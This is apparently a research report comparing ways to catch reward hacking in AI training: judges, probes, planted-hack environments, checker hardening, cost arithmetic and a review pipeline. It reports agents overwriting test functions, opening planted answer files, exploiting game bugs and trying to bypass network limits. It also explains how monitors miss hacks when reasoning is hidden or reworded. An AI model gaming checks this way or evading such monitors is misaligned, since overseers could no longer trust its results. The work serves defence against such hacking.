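The search cost about $0.05 per training run, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. The simple monitor cost $0.0028 for 48 responses, or about $0.00006 each. At that price, reading all 59,000 episodes of an average *SimHack* run would cost about $3.50 if they were as short as those responses. Agents' transcripts can cost far more to analyze. METR's analysis used roughly $300 of computing credits per transcript, although its agents did much more than give a verdict.

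### When a false alarm changes the training

False alarms do more harm if a judge's verdict automatically changes what the policy learns. *Steering RL Training* describes experiments on this with the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems. The environment was deliberately flawed so that a solution could replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. Without intervention, the model discovered this in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

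The researchers tried two ways of using a detector during training. A penalty subtracts points from the reward of any flagged response. Screening removes flagged responses from the update, so the policy learns nothing from them. They combined each with several detectors, running every combination three times:

- an exact detector, which knew whether each response was a hack
- the same detector with some of its answers flipped, to give an accuracy of 90% or 70%
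- a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity
- a model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5

With the exact detector, both approaches nearly eliminated hacking, and the models became better at programming than those trained in an environment without the flaw. Screening still left a hacking rate of 0.9%. Some responses solved the problem correctly but also tried to replace the tests. These didn't count as hacks, so training continued to reward them and they became more common.

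The models became worse at programming when the detector was less accurate. The correlation between detector accuracy and programming performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. Wrongly penalizing a good solution discourages whatever the model did well in it, while wrongly screening one out leaves fewer good examples to learn from. At equal accuracy, screening reduced programming performance by about 2.3 percentage points less than penalties did, but it was worse at preventing hacking. Four screening runs ended with hacking rates above 20%, compared with one penalty run.

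The model judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, but its accuracy during training was only about 50%, so it must have flagged a large share of the other responses. Some of these were correct solutions that also tried to replace the tests, which a stricter definition would count as hacks. The judge still gave some protection against hacking when used as a penalty, but it failed in two of three runs when used for screening. The models learned noticeably less with both uses.

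The penalty run that failed has a simple explanation. A correct answer in the right format earned 3.5 points and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. The penalty was 3 points, and the detector caught 90% of hacks, so the average reward for a hack was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

Hacking still received a higher reward than a wrong answer, and most honest answers to hard problems are wrong. A penalty of 4 points would have reduced the average reward for hacking to −0.1. But a correct solution that the detector wrongly flagged would then receive −0.5, less than a wrong answer.

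The same arithmetic applies to any detector. If it has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, and the penalty is $P$, a hack earns $3.5 - rP$ on average and a correct solution earns $3.5 - fP$. For hacks to earn less than wrong answers, and correct solutions to earn more, the penalty must satisfy

$$\frac{3}{r} < P < \frac{3}{f}$$

If wrong answers are never flagged, some penalty will do this whenever the detector flags hacks more often than correct solutions. But the penalty also weakens the incentive to be correct. With a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 50% and a penalty of 3.5, a hack earns 0.35 on average and a correct solution earns 1.75, half of what it should.

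Average hacking rates are only a rough guide to any one run, since most runs either avoided hacking almost completely or ended with rates of 40% to 60%. In one failed screening run, the detector removed so many responses that the few hacks it missed dominated the update. Each combination was run only three times, so the results are better evidence of how these methods can fail than of how often they fail.

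Used as a penalty, the probe reduced hacking to 0%, even though it was only about 80% accurate during training. The exact detector left an average of 15% when its accuracy was lowered to 90%. However, the probe needed labelled hacks to learn from and more computation. A run with it took about 3.5 hours on five GPUs, compared with about 3 hours on four, although the researchers think they could reduce this.

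Training against a judge can also teach a model to satisfy the judge.

### Environments with planted hacks

A different approach defines in advance which actions count as hacks, so detecting them requires no judgement. Roth and colleagues do this in text games with planted hacks, which they call hack-verifiable environments. A software layer checks each action and the agent's observation against a fixed rule for each hack, which returns 1 if the action triggers the hack and 0 otherwise.

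Roth and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model had five attempts at each game, and each attempt was three games in a row.

| Planted hack | What triggers it | Average share of attempts with the hack |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | Opening a file that contains the answer | 12.7% |
| Bug in the game | Exploiting it, for example by putting a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi | 34.8% |
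| Opponent's instructions | Reading them | 17.5% |
| Opponent's input | Writing to a file that feeds into it | 3.8% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average rate across the four hacks, 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, 28.5%. In further tests, models usually hacked more when the games were harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not eliminate them. When models played ten games in a row, a model that hacked once almost always hacked again.

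*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) later applied the method to 89 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a script put the official solution and tests in a folder called "admin" and set up file watchers to record any access to them. Five agents then attempted all the tasks under five sets of instructions, which produced 2,225 transcripts for about $2,500. Almost all of that was spent running the agents, because no model is needed to interpret the watchers' records.

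With no extra instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities lowered this to 15.9%, and telling it not to open solution or test files lowered it to zero. The same general warning raised the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47.7% to 59.8%. Gemini still hacked in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read that particular folder.

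The record of access is certain, but what the access means can be less clear. In the text games, an agent may open a file out of curiosity, and a weak model may trigger a bug because it has misunderstood the rules. The note in the admin folder, as printed in the paper, explains what the files are for but contains no instruction to keep out. In one task, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, told the user, and offered to redo the work without them. This counts as a hack, although many developers would regard it very differently from silently copying the answer.

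The restriction to planted hacks matters more because an agent that cheats in any other way counts as honest, so the measured rates are lower bounds. For example, the method would detect an agent that opened the planted tests and copied their expected outputs, but not one that wrote the hard-coded prime program from tests it was allowed to see.

A low rate on planted hacks may therefore be weak evidence about other kinds of hacking. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models behind the command-line agents on two other evaluations. On problems whose tests contradict the instructions, all four hacked 78% to 100% of the time, while on *EvilGenie* none exceeded 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often when it could open planted files and least often when the tests contradicted the instructions. Developers can use planted hacks to compare models or instructions, but they need another method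 to find hacks that nobody thought to plant.

### Repairing the checker

A developer can try to make hacks impossible instead of watching for them. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this for checkers by using a relatively weak model to repair them. They then tested the repaired checkers against stronger models, since developers have to prepare for more capable future agents.

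The first step moves the checker into a separate environment that the agent can't modify, and copies only the agent's output files there. After that, a loop of attacks and repairs begins:

1. An attacking model, which can read the checker's code, tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a judge confirms that it really cheated.
3. A repairing model changes the checker, the agent's environment or the list of files to copy.
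4. A reviewer model rejects repairs that weaken the tests or change the task.
5. The new checker must accept every solution in a collection of known honest ones.
6. A fresh model must solve the task honestly without seeing the checker.
7. If the repair passes, the attacker tries again on the new version.

In one programming task, the first step copied the agent's whole working folder, including test files the agent could have changed. The loop changed this step to copy only the file the agent was supposed to edit, and added its own tests.

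The table gives the results for 102 command-line tasks. In the middle columns, the attackers knew only the task, while in the last two they could read the checker's code.

| Model | Honest attempts that pass, before | After | Attacks that succeed, before | After | Attacks with the code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% | 92.5% | 43.5% | 7.8% | 82.4% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 91.2% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
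| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7% | 79.1% | 23.2% | 8.2% | 83.3% | 40.2% |

These are large improvements, and honest agents pass about as often as before. But an attacker that can read the checker still succeeds in 40% to 63% of attempts. Keeping the code secret helps only as long as agents can't find or infer it. The attackers were instructed to cheat, so the success rates measure how weak the checkers are, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them. The rates also depend on a model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which decided which passing attempts were hacks, including its own attempts.

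A stricter checker may also reject honest work. Zeng and colleagues compared their loop, which repeats the cycle of attack and repair, with a simpler method that collects up to 15 successful attacks and then makes one repair. Without the safeguards for honest solutions, the single repair reduced the success rate of Claude's attacks to 72.5% when it had the code, but it also reduced the share of honest attempts that passed from 94.4% to 83.0%. With the safeguards, 93.8% of honest attempts passed, but 83.3% of attacks succeeded. With the loop, fewer attacks succeeded than with either version of the single repair (63.1%), and 91.2% of honest attempts passed.

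The loop gets its outside information about correctness from known solutions and from models that can read the task. In the prime example, moving the checker to a separate environment would not stop the hard-coded program, because that program never touches the checker. An attacker could submit the program, and a repairing model that understood the task could add a test that rejects it. The loop ends when the attacker fails to find a new hack or the budget runs out, and a stronger agent may still find a new hack afterwards.

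## How do the methods compare on labour, false alarms and computation?

Suppose a training run produces 100,000 episodes, 1,000 of which are hacks, and a person needs ten minutes to read each episode. Reading them all would take one person about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. With a detector, people read only the episodes it flags.

A detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$ flags $1{,}000\,r$ hacks and $99{,}000\,f$ honest episodes. The six-detector ensemble built by Shihab and colleagues has a recall of 0.817 and a false positive rate of about 0.061, calculated from its published precision. It therefore flags 817 hacks and about 6,030 honest episodes. Checking all the flagged episodes takes about 1,140 hours, and reviewers never see the 183 hacks that the ensemble misses.

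| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Episodes to read | Hacks among them | Hacks missed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | | | 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 16,700 |
| Ratio threshold | 65.1% | 24.0% | 24,400 | 651 | 349 | 4,070 |
| Six-detector ensemble | 81.7% | 6.1% | 6,850 | 817 | 183 | 1,140 |
| Model judge, reasoning visible | 82.4% | 5% | 5,770 | 824 | 176 | 960 |
| Model judge, actions only | 44.0% | 5% | 5,390 | 440 | 560 | 900 |
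| Hidden tests for code | 50% | 1% | 1,490 | 500 | 500 | 250 |

The zero in the top row is correct only if readers recognise every hack. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted roughly 30% of wrong programs before the model's extra training. If readers miss 30% of hacks, they find 700 by reading everything and about 570 by reading only what the ensemble flags.

### Rates from different tests

The table applies these error rates to the same run, but they come from different test sets and may not carry over. The ensemble's rates come from games, simulated robots and navigation tasks, and the judge's come from command-line tasks. The rates for hidden tests come from programming problems with only 14 known hacks and four false alarms.

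A judge's measured accuracy may not carry over to other settings. Quan and colleagues conclude that changing the source of the transcripts affects a judge's measured performance as much as changing the judge. Accuracy also varies with the kind of hack. Their four strongest judges with full results were right on at least 98% of the examples about tampering with the reward code, but on only 54% to 72% of those about interfering with the test environment (at most 43 examples). Rates may also go out of date, since Anthropic writes that it gets harder to improve monitoring and to reduce reward hacking in training as models advance.

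The ensemble's ranking is especially uncertain. At the 18% false positive rate that Akter and colleagues later reported, it would flag about 18,600 episodes. Reading them would take 3,100 hours, and the ensemble would rank far below the judge.

The judge's recall of 82% may also be too high. Bercovich and colleagues had told the agents to look for ways to cheat, and Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that the judge could read this instruction in the hacked transcripts. Even a classifier that only counted words in an agent's first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97. When Belenky and colleagues repeated the test on transcripts without the instruction, and dropped those where the agent still referred to it, the judge's recall was 71%. At that recall, the judge would miss 287 hacks in the imagined run instead of 176, with almost the same amount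 of reading. However, METR found that the best judges caught 80% to 90% of bad behaviour at the same false positive rate on the human-reviewed part of MALT, so 82% is plausible for some tasks.

METR also found that hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on the detection of reward hacking, probably because a hack usually shows up in the code. That conflicts with the fall to 44% in the table. The kind of hack may explain part of the difference. In tests by Bercovich and colleagues, rewriting the reasoning reduced detection most for hacks that resemble honest work, such as a method that is far too simple but happens to pass.

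Ten minutes per episode is a guess, and reading times vary widely. People checking question-and-answer samples for *AgentHop* (2026) took a median of 88 seconds per sample. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each spent 25 to 50 hours checking every action and claim in 20 transcripts of research agents, or 75 to 150 minutes per transcript. A different reading time multiplies every row by the same factor, so the order stays the same. But at 150 minutes per episode, checking the ensemble's flags would take about 17,000 hours, slightly more than reading the whole run at ten minutes per episode.

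### Common hacks and rare ones

If a share $\pi$ of episodes are hacks, the number of real hacks per false alarm is

$$\frac{r}{f} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

A detector affects precision only through $r/f$, the ratio of its recall to its false positive rate. If both rates stay fixed, a change in the base rate of hacks therefore can't change which detector has the highest precision, but it can greatly change how much people must read to find each hack.

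| Method | 0.1% are hacks | 1% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 167 hours per hack | 17 hours | 50 minutes |
| Ratio threshold | 62 hours | 6.3 hours | 25 minutes |
| Judge, actions only | 19 hours | 2.0 hours | 15 minutes |
| Six-detector ensemble | 13 hours | 1.4 hours | 13 minutes |
| Judge, reasoning visible | 10 hours | 1.2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Hidden tests | 3.5 hours | 30 minutes | 11 minutes |

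The best choice can still change with the base rate, because methods with few false alarms may miss many hacks. Hidden tests are the most efficient method in the table but catch only half the hacks. The judge with reasoning visible catches more but requires more reading. Each additional hack it finds takes about 15 minutes of reading at a base rate of 20%, about 2.2 hours at 1% and about 21 hours at 0.1%. The judge is therefore probably worth using at 20%, but at the lower rates a team with limited time might prefer hidden tests alone.

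If 20% of episodes contain hacks, a team may not need a detector to discover the problem. A random sample of 14 episodes has a 95% chance of including at least one hack and takes less than two and a half hours to read. Finding every hack is much harder, since even the judge that sees the reasoning misses about 3,500 of the 20,000. Fixing the flaw the agent is exploiting may be a better use of time than looking for every hack.

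When 0.1% of episodes contain a hack, a detector helps even if nearly all its alarms are false. A reviewer would need to read about 3,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a hack, but only about 225 of the episodes flagged by the ensemble.

Some hacks are rarer still. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, reports that in about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to bypass network restrictions and download data that would shortcut the task. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would contain about 50 such attempts, and the judge would flag about 41 of them along with 5,000 honest episodes. Anthropic also reports one group of unwanted actions at a rate below 0.01% in its monitoring of completions.

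### Machine time

Most of these filters need little computation. Shihab and colleagues measured about 0.2 GPU-hours per 1,000 episodes for the ensemble, or 20 GPU-hours for the imagined run. They reduced computation by skipping the most demanding detectors on episodes where the lighter ones had already given high-confidence results. On average, the ensemble raised an alarm about 12 episodes after hacking began, so it could stop a run long before people had read much of it.

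Belenky and colleagues roughly estimate that a judge costs one cent per transcript of 10,000 tokens, or $1,000 for the run's 100,000 episodes. People would then spend 960 hours reading its flags, so labour would cost far more than computation. Computation becomes a serious limit only when models analyse each transcript in depth. METR's Hugging Face investigation cost roughly $300 per transcript, and at that rate 100,000 episodes would cost $30 million.

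Belenky and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled transcripts that needs much less computation. A network with 14 million parameters turns each transcript into 128 numbers, which a simple classifier uses to detect hacks. The detector takes about 0.1 seconds per transcript on a laptop, or under three hours for the imagined run. On the same 442 transcripts, it caught 91% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, while the judge caught 71%.

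The comparison favours the small detector because it had been trained on other tasks in the same benchmark. The detector also relies heavily on the agent's reasoning. On a larger test set, its recall fell from 83% to 9% without the reasoning, and a version trained on transcripts with no reasoning reached only 23%. A language model reworded the reasoning in 30 hacks that the detector had caught, and the detector then missed seven of them.

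### Why a proof does not fit the same sum

The first table can't include formal verification because a solver checks whether the policy satisfies a property and doesn't sort episodes into hacks and honest attempts. It therefore has no recall or false positive rate to apply to the 100,000 episodes. If the solver finds a counterexample, that behaviour may never have occurred in training, and it doesn't show which episodes were hacks.

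Formal verification can take little solver time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists times of roughly 6 to 25 seconds per instance on one of its benchmarks. At 25 seconds per instance, checking ten properties on 100 saved versions of the policy would take about seven hours, regardless of how many episodes the run had. Larger networks can take far longer, and language-model agents cannot yet be verified this way.

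People still have to write the properties. If each takes two working days to write and check, ten take 160 hours. That is less time than it takes to read the judge's flags, but the guarantee covers only the ten listed behaviours and gives no information about any others.

Verification can indirectly help a developer check episodes. If a tool has mapped the region where a policy makes a forbidden choice, the developer could flag every episode that enters it. On one control task in the comparison by Marzari and colleagues, a probabilistic tool mapped 90% of the region in 66 seconds with an error of 0.3%, while an exact tool, which allowed no error, mapped 79% in 656 seconds. Exact tools often run out of memory on larger networks.

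### The methods side by side

The labour figures below are for the imagined run with a 1% base rate.

| Method | Labour | False alarms | Computation | Hacks it tends to miss | Information needed about the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | 16,700 hours | Few, mostly disputes over what counts as a hack | None | Wrong answers that look right to a reader | Readers who understand the task |
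| Ratio threshold | 4,070 hours | 24% of honest episodes | Very little | Small gaps between proxy and true reward | A true reward for every episode |
| Six-detector ensemble | 1,140 hours | 6%, or possibly 18% | About 20 GPU-hours | Small gaps and gradual changes | A true reward for every episode, plus normal examples |
| Hidden tests for code | 250 hours | About 1% | One more test run per program | Failed attempts, and errors on untested inputs | Extra inputs with correct answers |
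| Model judge | 900 to 960 hours | 5%, set by the threshold | About $1,000 | Hacks that resemble honest work, especially without the reasoning | The task description, and sometimes the grader's code |
| Small trained detector | About 960 hours | 5%, set by the threshold | Under three hours on a laptop | Hacks with hidden or reworded reasoning | Thousands of labelled transcripts |
| Planted hacks | Setting up each task | Almost none, though the agent's intent may be unclear | Very little | Everything that nobody planted | A list of forbidden actions |
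| Formal verification | Writing specifications | None if the specification is right | Seconds to days per property on small networks | Everything outside the specification | A precise property, and a model of the environment for whole episodes |

Hidden tests do well because they add information about the right answer, but they are only available for tasks where someone can write them.

### One pipeline, worked through

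These methods work better in combination. Suppose a team runs the judge with reasoning visible on the imagined run:

1. The judge reads all 100,000 episodes for about $1,000 and flags 5,770, including 824 hacks.
2. People read the flagged episodes in about 960 hours and clear the 4,950 honest ones.
3. People also read 2,000 random episodes from the 94,230 that the judge did not flag, which takes another 330 hours.

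The total is about 1,300 hours, or 8% of the time needed to read everything.

The judge reads episodes that people have no time for. People then check its verdicts for false alarms, so that no honest episode loses its reward on the judge's verdict alone. If the team wants a closer analysis, it can reduce computation by examining only the confirmed hacks. At $300 per transcript, this would cost about $250,000 instead of $30 million.

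IT Brief UK describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI for its internal coding agents. A monitor processes the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and people see only the interactions that appear problematic. The monitor covers more than 99.9% of the traffic.

Reviewers need the random sample because they can't tell from the flagged episodes how many hacks the judge missed. The unflagged episodes contain 176 hacks, so a sample of 2,000 should include three or four. If reviewers find four, they would estimate about 190 missed hacks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 480. A sample of 300 would take less time to review but would probably contain no hacks.

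Checking a fixed percentage can be wasteful on a large run. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) proposes a related system for rating voice assistants in which people fully review the two most contentious criteria and check 10% of the rest. That is reasonable for the 100 sessions a week it considers, which would take three human raters about 35 hours in total to score. In the imagined run, a 10% check would mean reading 9,400 unflagged episodes, which would take about 1,570 hours, more than the time spent on the flagged ones.

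Adding another detector may not help much if both rely on the same signs. Belenky and colleagues used 500 transcripts, 167 of them hacks, to compare their main detector with the version trained without reasoning. Counting a transcript as a hack if either detector flagged it raised the number of detected hacks from 143 to 150, but added 43 false alarms.

The random sample reveals only the hacks that reviewers recognise. If they miss 30% of the hacks they read, they will underestimate the number the judge missed by 30%. For programming tasks, the team could also run hidden tests on every unflagged program, which would expose the hard-coded prime program even if both the judge and a reviewer had accepted it.
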